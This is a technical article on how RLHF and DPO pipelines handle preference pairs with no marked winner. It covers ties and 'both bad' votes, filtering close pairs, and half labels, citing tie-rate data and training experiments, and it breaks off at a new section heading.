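# Handling preference examples that lack a preferred answer in RLHF training data

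## Why preference training needs a winner, and how one goes missing

Preference tuning trains a language model on choices between answers. It usually follows two other stages, in which the model learns to continue text from an enormous corpus and then learns from demonstrations how to respond to a request. The best-known version of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks RLHF into three steps: train a language model that can follow requests, collect human preferences and fit a second model to them, then optimize the language model against the second model's scores.

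A language model produces two answers to one prompt, and an annotator marks one as better. The prompt and its two answers form a preference pair, in which the answer marked better is the winner and the other is the loser. People find comparing two answers much easier than writing a good one, which is largely why the field settled on comparisons.

Often, though, a preference pair has no marked winner. Both answers may have been fine or useless, the annotator may not have known which was better, or nobody may have opened the pair. Whatever the reason, such a pair is called an undecided pair, and the standard training formulas don't cover it.

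### From a choice to a loss

The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests from 1952. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on their rewards like this:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

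Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, and the difference inside the last bracket is the reward gap. With a gap of 0, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. The answer with the higher reward has a 73% chance when the gap is 1 and a 95% chance when it is 3.

Two features of this formula cause most of the trouble with undecided pairs. First, it has only two outcomes, whose probabilities sum to one, so it leaves no probability for a tie. Second, it depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so adding ten to both doesn't change the prediction. Two excellent answers and two terrible ones can both have a gap of zero, and a single comparison in this model cannot record whether the annotator saw the good pair or the bad one.

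A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to give each answer such a reward. In practice it is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Writing $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser, its training loss on one pair is

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is small when the reward model scores the winner well above the loser, and large when it scores the loser higher. Once the reward model is trained, reinforcement learning tunes the language model to maximize reward minus a penalty. The penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's output distribution has moved from that of the reference model, the model from which tuning started.

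Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on a bit of algebra. For any reward function, the language model that best trades reward against the KL penalty has a known form: it takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and divides by a normalizing term $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Turn that around to solve for the reward and the result is

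$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi$ is the tuned model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible answer, which is hopeless. But $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels as soon as one reward is subtracted from another, and the Bradley-Terry model only ever uses the difference. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

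$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The expression in the large brackets is the reward gap in DPO. It is the change in the winner's log-probability since tuning began, minus the same change for the loser, multiplied by $\beta$. It plays the same role as the difference between the two reward-model scores in the other loss.

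### One row without a winner

A complete preference example has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, and the loss uses all three. In *DPO Trainer*, a page of Hugging Face's documentation for the widely used open-source training library TRL, the example prompt is "The sky is", the chosen answer is "blue." and the rejected answer is "green."

Now take a row of a less convenient kind. The prompt is a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. Answer 1 is "Air scatters blue light more than red light." Answer 2 is "The shorter wavelengths in sunlight scatter more strongly off air molecules." The annotator shrugs and presses "tie". Suppose the reward model currently gives answer 1 a reward of 1.2 and answer 2 a reward of 0.7:

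| Answer in the winner's slot | Reward gap | Loss | Effect of the training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.5 | 0.47 | raises answer 1 relative to answer 2 |
| Answer 2 | −0.5 | 0.97 | raises answer 2 relative to answer 1 |

Without a preferred answer, a preference example has two possible losses, one for each choice of winner, and they would update the model in opposite directions. Nothing in the example determines which one to use, so the loss can't be computed until someone labels a winner.

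At the first step of DPO training, the order of the answers affects the update but not the loss. The tuned model is still identical to the reference model, so every reward gap is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, in either order. The update raises the probability of the answer in the winner's slot and lowers that of the other. Rafailov and colleagues show that the size of the update also grows with how wrongly the model currently orders the pair. In the row above, naming answer 1 the winner gives the update a weight of 0.38, while naming answer 2 gives it a weight of 0.62. An arbitrary winner therefore changes the model most when it contradicts what the model has already learned.

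The software also requires a winner. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, the library's DPO trainer and reward-model trainer both expect a "preference" dataset, with columns for the chosen answer, the rejected answer and (preferably) the prompt. The format has no column or value for a tie. The library also has a function that splits pairs into single answers with true-or-false labels, for the trainers that accept those, but Hugging Face's *Data Utilities* lists "chosen" and "rejected" as required columns there as well. Someone therefore has to decide what to do with an undecided pair before the trainer starts, and in many projects that decision is probably one line in a preprocessing script.

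### What a missing winner reveals about the answers

The right decision depends on why the winner is missing, because the causes carry very different information. There are six worth separating.

The first reason, and the one most people have in mind, is that the annotator read both answers and found them equally good. Such a tie is evidence that the reward gap is close to zero, and it also suggests that both answers are acceptable. Votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models, fit this explanation. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) looked at pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes. The median tie rate was 11.4%, but it rose to 21.1% among pairs of models that were nearly even, and tie rate and winning margin had a correlation of −0.575. These results describe models on average, not any single pair of answers, but they are what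 one would expect if people press "tie" when they see little difference.

Suppose instead that the annotator rejected both answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, model the voter as someone with a threshold of acceptable quality, who votes "both are bad" when even the better answer falls below it. On this model, the vote places both answers below the threshold but doesn't determine the gap between them, so it doesn't justify recording the pair as a tie between two equally poor answers.

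Their data support this. They tracked 1,260,967 votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair of models, the share of both-bad votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of votes naming a winner fell by 1.62 points and the share of ties stayed flat. Voters seem to have grown pickier, rejecting both answers in comparisons where they would earlier have picked one. If so, a fair number of both-bad pairs have a better answer that the voter didn't name. Individual voters also became stricter (by 1.90 points a month, among those who voted over at least a month), so a both-bad label from 2023 does not mean quite the same as one from 2024.

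Sometimes the annotator cannot tell which answer is better. An answer may break off halfway or make a medical claim that the annotator cannot check, or the two answers may respond to different readings of an ambiguous prompt. In these cases, the missing winner provides some information about the annotator or the task but almost none about the answers. The reward gap between them could still be very large, and a specialist might have picked the better one in seconds.

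A pair can also lack a winner because annotators disagree. If two pick answer 1 and two pick answer 2, a majority vote produces no preferred answer. The Bradley-Terry model treats an even split as a reward gap of zero, since that gap predicts a 50% chance for each answer. But each annotator had a preference, and the two groups may want different things, such as brevity and thoroughness. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) preserves the disagreement by recording, for each pair, the fraction of annotators who preferred the majority's answer. In a dataset with four annotators per pair, two crowdworkers and two domain experts, it left out individual judgements marked as ties, which makes sense if the goal is to measure disagreement rather than indifference.

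A pair may also have no label because nobody ever judged it. The French government runs a comparison site much like Chatbot Arena. By 7 February 2026, it had collected over 600,000 prompts but only 250,000 preference votes (*compar:IA*, 2026). *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) uses a release with 641,277 conversation turns and roughly 208,000 reactions. (Visitors can chat for several turns and vote once, so the difference between those counts overstates the number of abandoned comparisons.) We can't infer an unlabelled pair's reward gap from the missing label, and its winner may be obvious.

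Finally, a dataset's creators may have collected a label and then discarded it. *What Wins a Vote?* drops ties and turns without a vote, and keeps 137,293 decisive French votes. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) releases 6,858 comparisons of AI-built websites, with every tie removed. Both are reasonable choices for those projects, but anyone who downloads the website comparisons will see only cases in which people had a preference. Aggregation also discards information, on a smaller scale. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) reduces several human judgements of the same pair to one majority-vote label, so a single "tie" in such a table could mean either that every judge was indifferent or that the judges disagreed.

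### How the labelling form creates ties, or hides them

Whether a dataset contains undecided pairs depends a good deal on the rating scale. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the common scales. One has five points, running from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early RLHF work used an eight-point scale, which has no middle point. This is a forced choice, a labelling task with no tie option, so even indifferent annotators must pick a winner and the dataset has no undecided pairs. Annotators can signal doubt by choosing a point near the centre of the scale, but the ratings are reduced to a winner and a loser before the reward model trains, which makes near-random picks look the same as firm preferences.

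Chatbot Arena offers four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. It added the fourth on 29 April 2023, so earlier tie votes don't show whether both answers were good or bad. Public copies of the data store the last two as "tie" and "tie (bothbad)", and a script that matches any label containing "tie" will merge them.

Other annotation forms combine different reasons for a missing preference into one option. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gave its annotators A, B and "Tie" (for equally good answers), plus a button for "Both bad / cannot judge". It told them they need not force a preference, which helps. But the last button covers both pairs of wrong answers and items that no one could judge reliably, and these cases need different handling.

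Some datasets start with only a score for each answer, and whoever prepares the data turns the scores into pairs. A pair with equal scores becomes a tie. *BayesJudge* (2026) did this with SummEval, a set of human ratings of machine-written summaries, and got ties in 14.69% of 8,000 judgements. Builders of training sets often avoid ties through the way they choose pairs. For UltraFeedback, a popular collection of scored answers, they paired the top-scoring answer with a randomly drawn lower-scoring one, so two answers with equal scores are never paired.

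The number of ties such a conversion produces depends as much on the scale as on the answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a language model judge produced ties on 59.8% of pairs when it scored answers one at a time, but on only 3.9% when it compared the two answers directly. On the 3,662 pairs where the single scores tied but the reference judgement favoured one answer, the direct comparison was 78.5% accurate, well above what random picking would achieve, so most of those ties came from a coarse scale.

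### How common undecided pairs are

In the HUMAINE study, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the US and UK each talked to two anonymous models side by side for at least three turns. They then picked the better model or declared a tie on each of five questions.

| Data | Judgements | Tie | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, May 2023 to August 2024 (Chen and colleagues) | 1,795,852 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
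| HUMAINE, "overall winner" (Petrova and colleagues) | 119,890 over all five questions | 10% | not offered |
| HUMAINE, "trust, ethics and safety" (Petrova and colleagues) | as above | 65% | not offered |
| SummEval, scores turned into pairs (*BayesJudge*) | 8,000 | 14.69% | not offered |

On Chatbot Arena, more than a third of the votes name no winner, and almost half of those reject both answers. In the HUMAINE rows, the people and conversations stay the same, but the tie rate moves from 10% to 65% because the question changed. Most casual conversations give people no reason to find one model less ethical than another, so a tie on ethics may often mean "this never came up", which is closer to a pair that nobody could judge than to a pair of equally ethical answers. People aged 55 and over also called a tie slightly more often than people aged 18 to 34 (12.5% versus 9.7%).

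All of these numbers come from evaluation work. The share of undecided pairs in the data that commercial laboratories buy for training is unknown because, as Lambert notes, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

A training pipeline that meets an undecided pair can treat it in one of these ways:

| Treatment | What happens to the undecided pair |
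|---|---|
| Discard it | The pair leaves the training set. |
| Label the answers as equal | Each answer gets a half label, meaning a 50% chance of being the winner, or a softened label near that value. |
| Model the tie as an outcome | The loss function gains a third possible result beside the two wins. |
| Use the tie against spurious features | The pair helps to teach the model that a property such as length, which goes along with good answers without making them good, does not earn reward by itself. |
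| Infer or supply a winner | A person names a winner after all, or a model assigns one (a pseudo-label). |
| Score each answer separately | The pair splits into two answers, each with its own pointwise label, such as a thumbs-up or a score. |

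## Discarding examples without a winner

The simplest way to handle an undecided pair is to delete it before training. Every remaining pair has a winner and a loser, so standard loss functions and training libraries work without changes.

Many filters also delete pairs in which an annotator named a winner but the two answers were close. The main experiments on discarding test these wider filters, so they provide only indirect evidence about discarding real ties.

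### How a filter chooses what to delete

The narrowest filter keeps a row only if the annotator labeled one answer as better. It deletes every other row, whatever the reason for the missing winner. If 1,000 votes were split in the same proportions as Chatbot Arena's, this filter would delete 357 of them.

Another kind of filter uses scores from human raters, a language model judge or a reward model. The script deletes a pair if the scores of its two answers are closer than some threshold. If annotators grade the strength of their preference, the script can use that grade instead and drop every pair marked only "slightly better". Keeping the 60% of pairs with the widest gaps would cut the 643 pairs to 386.

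Another option is to have several annotators judge each pair and keep it only if enough of them pick the same answer. With a small panel, the result depends heavily on chance. If three annotators have to be unanimous, a pair on which people split evenly will still pass 25% of the time, while a pair on which 90% of people prefer the same answer will fail 27% of the time. Larger panels are more reliable, but they require more judgements. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) calculates that estimating the split on one pair with a 10% margin of error takes 28 to 97 judgements, depending on the confidence level, if the true share preferring one answer is between 30% and 70%.

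Whichever rule the script uses, it outputs a file of prompts, winners and losers. The file doesn't show how many pairs the script discarded or why, so that information is lost unless someone logs it.

### A legal dataset that lost two thirds of its comparisons

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, describe in detail how they filtered pairs of responses. They wanted reward models that favour legal answers supported by retrieved documents, and refusals when the documents don't contain the answer. They took 100 expert-written questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, and matched each with six different sets of ten passages, only three of which included the passage needed to answer. Four language models then responded to every combination of question and passages. The four responses to each combination form six pairs,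 which gives 100 × 6 × 6 = 3,600 comparisons.

A language model judge labelled each response on its own, and a fixed rule turned the labels into preferences. When the passages contained the answer, the rule checked in order whether each response attempted an answer, whether the passages supported it, whether it was correct and whether it was complete. The first difference decided the winner. When the passages didn't contain the answer, a refusal beat an attempt and the other labels were ignored. If the rule found no difference, the pair was a tie and the filter deleted it. The filter kept 1,220 pairs, or 34%.

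Much of that loss was unavoidable under the rule. When a question's passages don't contain the answer and all four responses are readable, four of the six pairs have a winner if two models refuse and two make something up. If only one model refuses, three pairs do. If all four refuse, or all four make something up, none do. The rule therefore discards at least a third of these comparisons.

The troubling case is when all four models invent an answer, because the dataset exists to correct that behaviour. The judge has labelled all four responses as attempts to answer a question that the models should have refused, but there is no refusal to serve as the winner, so the question and its passages are left out of training.

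Franzone and colleagues also checked how much the pairs depend on the choice of judge. When they rebuilt the preferences from other judges' labels, 91.7% of the surviving pairs kept the same winner and 1.2% reversed. The remaining 7% presumably became ties. If so, the judges disagreed more often about whether a pair had a winner than about which answer won.

### Work that starts from filtered data

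Other recent papers describe preference data that already excludes undecided pairs. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on pairs of preferred and non-preferred responses, with a separate dataset for each of two models. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) excludes ties by definition. It defines an annotation as "non-tied", with a direction and a strength grade of at least 1. The method can therefore treat weak and strong preferences differently, but it has no grade for the absence of a preference.

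Some filters remove pairs with bad winners instead of close pairs. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes one called fDPO, which drops a pair when the model in training produces an answer with a higher reward than the pair's winner. If annotators were forced to choose a winner, this should catch many pairs in which both answers were bad, since a poor winner is easy to beat. A filter on the score gap can miss those pairs. If one answer is useless and the other is harmful, the gap may be wide enough that the useless answer stays in the data as a winner.

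### The case for a smaller, cleaner dataset

A single label is a crude record of a close call. Suppose a share $p$ of annotators would prefer the marked winner. An ideal loss would weight the two possible orders by $p$ and $1-p$, but a dataset with one label per pair puts all the weight on one order. Writing $g$ for the reward gap, the slope of the ideal loss is $\sigma(g) - p$ and the slope of the one-label loss is $\sigma(g) - 1$. The difference between them is the error in the training step:

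$$\big(\sigma(g) - p\big) - \big(\sigma(g) - 1\big) = 1 - p$$

The error is 0.05 for a pair that 95% of people would order the same way, and 0.5 for a pair that splits people evenly. If each label comes from an annotator chosen at random, these errors cancel out over enough pairs, but the dataset needs more examples as a result.

Lin and colleagues make a related argument from the value of the loss instead of its slope. They conclude that the mismatch between the ideal and the actual loss is smaller when $p$ is high on average and varies little between pairs, which favours keeping the pairs with wide gaps. Their argument is weak where it multiplies a term in $p$ by a term in the reward gap as if the two were unrelated, because their method estimates $p$ from that gap. Without this step, the mismatch for one pair is $(1-p)$ times the size of the gap, which is zero when the gap is zero. The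 argument from the slope doesn't have this problem, so it is the better theoretical reason to drop coin flips.

Experiments give more direct support. Wang, Zheng and colleagues studied HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences, in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (January 2024). They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders. For each pair, they subtracted the marked loser's score from the marked winner's and averaged the difference across the ten models. A negative average means that the marked loser scored higher on average. They sorted the pairs by this average, split them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each group.

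| Pairs used for training | Average gap | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | negative | worse than chance |
| Next 20% | around zero | about 50% |
| Remaining 60% | positive | well above chance, though the top 10% alone was not the best group |

One example shows why there is so little to learn from the pairs in the second row. A user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One answer asks what kind of running interests them, and the other asks what kind of program they want. The average gap is 0.0027, and it's hard to see what a model could learn from preferring either answer.

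The lowest group has a different problem, which is labelling mistakes rather than close calls. In one of its pairs, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The marked winner is "That's a tough one," while the loser is a full paragraph of sensible advice, and the average gap is −5.86. When Wang and colleagues swapped winner and loser throughout the lowest 20%, those pairs became useful for training. Consistent with this, GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 validation pairs with the strongest preferences, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the 500 at the bottom.

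Lin and colleagues evaluated the trained language model itself. They trained one reward model on all their HH-RLHF training pairs, ranked the pairs by the gap between the scores it gave the two answers, and kept subsets ranging from the top 40% to the top 90%. For comparison, they drew random subsets of the same sizes. They trained a new reward model on each subset and used it for reinforcement learning, then had GPT-4 compare the tuned model's answers with the preferred answers in the test set. They repeated the comparison with DPO.

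| Model | Win rate, all pairs | Best random subset (share kept) | Best filtered subset (share kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |
| Llama 2 7B, with DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% (90%) | 73.6% (60%) |

The filtered subsets beat the random ones by 6 to 11 points, which is a lot for a method that only removes data. However, each subset figure is the best of several sizes, while the full dataset was tried only once, so comparisons with the full dataset favour both kinds of subset. On Mistral, training on a random 60% of the pairs also beat training on all of them by 4.5 points, so differences of a few points may be noise.

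Discarding too many pairs also hurt results, which were generally best with 50% to 60% of the pairs. Lin and colleagues suspect that a reward model trained on only the most clear-cut preferences learns something too simple. Reward models trained on the filtered pairs were no better at picking the winner on held-out pairs than those trained on random subsets. They were only more confident, so something other than accuracy must explain the better chat models.

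Their filter also misses some problem pairs because it ranks pairs by the size of the gap and ignores its sign. It would count a pair like the one about studying for a test as a strong preference.

A filter that halves the dataset halves the length of a training pass. But this filter ranks the pairs with a reward model that must first be trained on all of them, so it reduces total compute only if a suitable reward model already exists or the filtered data is used several times.

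The savings on annotation are clearer. According to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, the information in one judgement grows roughly with the square of the distance from an even split, so a pair that people split 55 to 45 needs about 25 times as many judgements as one they split 75 to 25. That analysis is about evaluating models, but the same arithmetic applies to a team with a fixed labelling budget, which will often gain more from labelling new pairs than from collecting more votes on an old tie.

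### Choosing pairs so that few are close

A pipeline can also avoid close pairs before anyone labels them. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers to a prompt and a judge picks the best as the winner. The loser is either the worst answer or a random one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analysed what a reward model learns from such pairs.

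Pairing the best of several answers with the worst is a very strict filter against close pairs. Two answers count as close here if they are within 20 percentile points of each other in a ranking of every answer the model might give to the prompt. If the model writes only two answers, 36% of pairs are close. If it writes four and the pipeline pairs the best with the worst, the share drops to 2.7%. With eight answers, it is below 0.01%.

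To find out what the reward model learns, Pukdee and colleagues start with a simplified version in which the loser is a separate random answer from the same model. There the learned reward is the logarithm of a ratio: how often an answer comes out best of N, divided by how often the model writes it. If no single answer is very common, this comes to

$$r(x,y) \approx (N-1)\log F(x,y) + c(x)$$

where $F(x,y)$ is the share of the model's own answers that $y$ beats and $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The reward model gets the order of the answers right. But the gap between two answers depends on how many of the model's other answers fall between them, and not on how much better one is. It also grows with N. An answer that beats 90% of the model's output leads one that beats half of it by 0.59 when N is 2 and by 4.1 when N is 8, although neither answer has changed. For the versions that people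 use in practice, there is no such neat formula, but the learned rewards approach those of the simplified versions as N grows.

A larger N in best-of-N sampling makes each comparison more decisive and leaves fewer comparisons between middling answers. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when labels are cheap and plentiful. Their theory assumes a judge who always finds the best answer and never sees a tie. In practice, judges do see ties, for example when all N answers to an easy question are equally correct and there is no best one to pick.

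### What close pairs can still teach

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, agree that close pairs are bad for DPO but think it is a mistake to discard them. They used UltraFeedback, in which language models scored the answers, and measured closeness by the difference between the two scores. When they trained LLaMA-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three bands of score difference, the results got worse as the difference got smaller.

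One suspected problem is likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of both answers. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' changes in log-probability. If the winner's log-probability falls by 2 and the loser's falls by 5, the reward gap is the same as if the winner's rises by 3 and the loser's doesn't change. When the two answers are nearly the same, lowering the probability of one can easily lower the probability of the other.

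MixDPO first runs DPO on the pairs with larger score differences, starting with the largest. It then trains the model to imitate only the winners of the 7,387 closest pairs, whose scores differ by less than 0.5. The table compares MixDPO with DPO on all pairs and with SelectiveDPO, an earlier method that discards difficult pairs. Both benchmarks use a language model judge to compare answers with those of an older GPT-4 model, and the AlpacaEval 2 figures correct for the judge's bias toward long answers.

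| Model and benchmark | DPO on all pairs | SelectiveDPO | MixDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 9.37% | 8.85% | 14.42% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, Arena-Hard | 20.4% | 20.5% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 5.14% | 3.91% | 7.67% |
| Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | 10.0% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 2.38% | 3.12% | 3.45% |

MixDPO's advantage on AlpacaEval 2 doesn't extend to Arena-Hard, where it scores below both other methods on LLaMA-3-8B. On Qwen2.5-7B, it scores barely above the method that discards examples without a winner.

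In a separate test on LLaMA-3-8B, Pang and colleagues isolated the effect of discarding close pairs. They ran the same DPO stage and then either stopped or trained the model to imitate the winners of those pairs. Imitation clearly raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score and lowered the uncorrected score only slightly. This is good evidence that discarding the pairs wasted useful data, at least by the length-corrected measure, though the benefit may have come from imitating good answers in general rather than from close pairs in particular. The benefit also depended heavily on the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 cut the score from 14.42% to 6.48%, and at 1.5 the score fell to 3.80%, almost exactly where the model had been before any preference training.

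These pairs all had a nominal winner to imitate. When two good answers are truly tied, a pipeline could train the model to imitate either one, or both. When both answers are bad, imitation would teach the model a bad answer, so deleting the pair is safer.

### Why the deleted pairs are not a random sample

Deleting undecided pairs shrinks the dataset and also skews it toward easier comparisons, because annotators are more likely to leave hard pairs undecided.

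Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention*, measured how abstention varies with difficulty in a dataset of 2,999 consumer complaints. Ten annotators sorted the complaints into product categories and could abstain. When the complaints were ranked by a trained classifier's uncertainty about the category, annotators gave an answer 97.2% of the time in the tenth with the lowest uncertainty and 82.7% of the time in the tenth with the highest. Abstentions were therefore about six times as common in the most uncertain tenth. This was a classification task, not a preference task, and an abstention is closer to "cannot judge" than to a tie, but people who compare long technical answers probably behave similarly.

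The same work shows that an abstention can itself be informative. If people abstain more often on borderline cases, an abstention suggests that the case is borderline, and deleting the row loses that information. The information may help only a little. In the one simulated setting with a clear benefit, using it to choose which items to send to annotators reduced the classifier's excess error by 23%, or about 0.01 percentage points.

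Discarding examples can do more harm when it removes the hard ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on building those models, describes this happening with fine-tuning data for code. An earlier version of Llama 3 gave each example one point for correctness and one for style, and Meta kept only the examples that earned both. Benchmark results fell, mainly because the filter had removed a disproportionate number of difficult prompts. Meta then revised the answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed. The filter scored single answers rather than preference pairs, but a rule that deletes every prompt without a clear winner could easily remove too many hard prompts as well.

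Filters that rely on a reward model add their own bias. A small gap in scores may mean that the answers are equally good, or that the reward model can't distinguish them. Suppose two proofs look alike and one contains a subtle error. A weak reward model will score them about the same, and the filter will delete a pair that could have trained it to detect the error. Coarse scores have a similar effect, since a direct comparison would find one answer better in many of the ties they produce.

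Discarding ties also disproportionately removes comparisons between answers of similar quality, since these end in ties more often than others. These comparisons matter most later, during reinforcement learning, when the reward model scores answers that all come from the same language model and many are similar in quality.

Some of the imbalance is easy to prevent. Lin and colleagues kept the ratio of helpfulness pairs to harmlessness pairs the same before and after filtering. The same method works for any category that the dataset records, such as language or topic. It can't prevent filtering from removing too many of the hard prompts within a category unless the dataset also records which prompts are hard.

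## Training on undecided pairs with equal or softened labels

A pipeline can also keep a tied pair and train the reward model to give both answers the same reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, equal rewards mean each answer has a 50% chance of winning, so the training label for a tie can be 0.5.

### Three ways to enter a tie

The most direct way is a half label, which counts each answer as half a winner. Write $d$ for the reward gap, here the reward of answer 1 minus that of answer 2. The loss is then the average of the two losses the pair would have with either answer as the winner:

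$$L_{\text{half}}(d) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-d)$$

Its slope is

$$\frac{dL_{\text{half}}}{dd} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1-\sigma(d)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(d) = \sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The slope of the loss is negative when the gap is below zero and positive when it is above. The loss therefore has a single minimum at zero, and training moves the gap toward zero from either side.

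Another way is to pick the winner by coin flip and record it. The slope is $\sigma(d)-1$ if answer 1 wins and $\sigma(d)$ if answer 2 wins. The average is $\sigma(d)-\tfrac{1}{2}$, the same as for the half label.

The pair can also go into the dataset twice, once with each answer as the winner. The two slopes then add up to $2\sigma(d)-1$, twice the slope of the half label.

Suppose the reward model currently scores answer 1 higher by 1, so that $\sigma(d)$ is 0.731:

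| How the tie enters the data | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Half label | 0.813 | 0.231 |
| Random winner, answer 1 drawn | 0.313 | −0.269 |
| Random winner, answer 2 drawn | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| Both orders, added together | 1.627 | 0.462 |

A label of 0.5 shrinks the reward gap between the two responses, with a loss slope of 0.231. Picking a winner at random gives the same slope on average, but it widens the gap half the time.

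The half label needs a trainer that accepts a target between 0 and 1. Random winners and reversed copies work with any trainer that takes a chosen and a rejected answer, which probably explains much of their appeal. But reversed copies give each tie double weight. If a pipeline used them for all 357 undecided votes from the earlier sample of 1,000, ties would fill 714 of 1,357 rows, more than half the dataset. Weighting each copy by one half fixes this, if the trainer allows weights.

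### The cost of flipping a coin

The two possible slopes for a random winner differ by 1 at every gap, so the noise, measured as their standard deviation, is always 0.5. At a gap of 1, that is about twice the average slope of 0.231. At a gap of 0.1, the average slope is 0.025 and the noise is 20 times as large. Averaging over many ties reduces the noise, but it would take about 400 ties with that gap and the same effect on the model to reduce it to the size of the average slope.

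Picking winners at random also disturbs pairs the model already has right. When the gap is zero, the loss with a half label has a slope of zero, so the pair changes nothing, while the loss with a random winner has a slope of 0.5 in one direction or the other.

If the script draws the winners only once and then trains for several passes over the data, a large model can memorize the coin flips, because the loss on a pair with a fixed winner keeps falling as the gap grows. Drawing a new winner on each pass makes this less likely. Including both orders in the data leaves no single winner to memorize, but the two copies still push the model in opposite directions if they land in different batches.

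The harm from random labels depends on how many there are. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analysed DPO and related methods on data in which each label has the same chance of being flipped. If that chance is one half, the trained model's expected error on new pairs is also one half, no better than guessing. Below one half, under their theory the model can learn to order nearly all pairs correctly if the preferences are clear-cut and the dataset is large enough. The closer the flip rate is to one half, the more data this takes. Their flips affect pairs that do have a better answer, so the result doesn't translate directly to ties. It does suggest that assigning random labels to a modest share of the data does limited harm. Even so, half labels avoid the extra noise, so a pipeline that can use them has no good reason to assign labels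 at random.

### What equality means in DPO

Rearranging DPO's reward gap to compare the two answers' probabilities gives

$$d = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

Setting $d$ to zero gives

$$\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

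When two answers are labeled as equal, the loss is lowest if the tuned model keeps the reference model's ratio of probabilities for them. If the reference model is three times as likely to write answer 1 as answer 2, the tuned model should be too. The equal label is easy to misread as an instruction to make the two answers equally probable.

At the start of DPO training, every gap is zero, so half labels have no effect on the first step. A model trained only on half labels would never change. They have an effect only after the decided pairs have moved the model, when they counteract changes that favour one tied answer over the other.

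That resistance is weak at first. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a common setting, doubling the ratio of the two probabilities produces a gap of 0.069 and a slope of 0.017, compared with a slope of −0.5 for a decided pair at the start of training. For the gap to reach 1, the ratio has to change by a factor of about 22,000. Because the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, this takes an average change of only about 5% per token across 200 tokens.

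The half label also restricts only the ratio, so both answers can still become less likely. Pang and colleagues suspected that this likelihood displacement occurs in close pairs.

### Where the half label comes from

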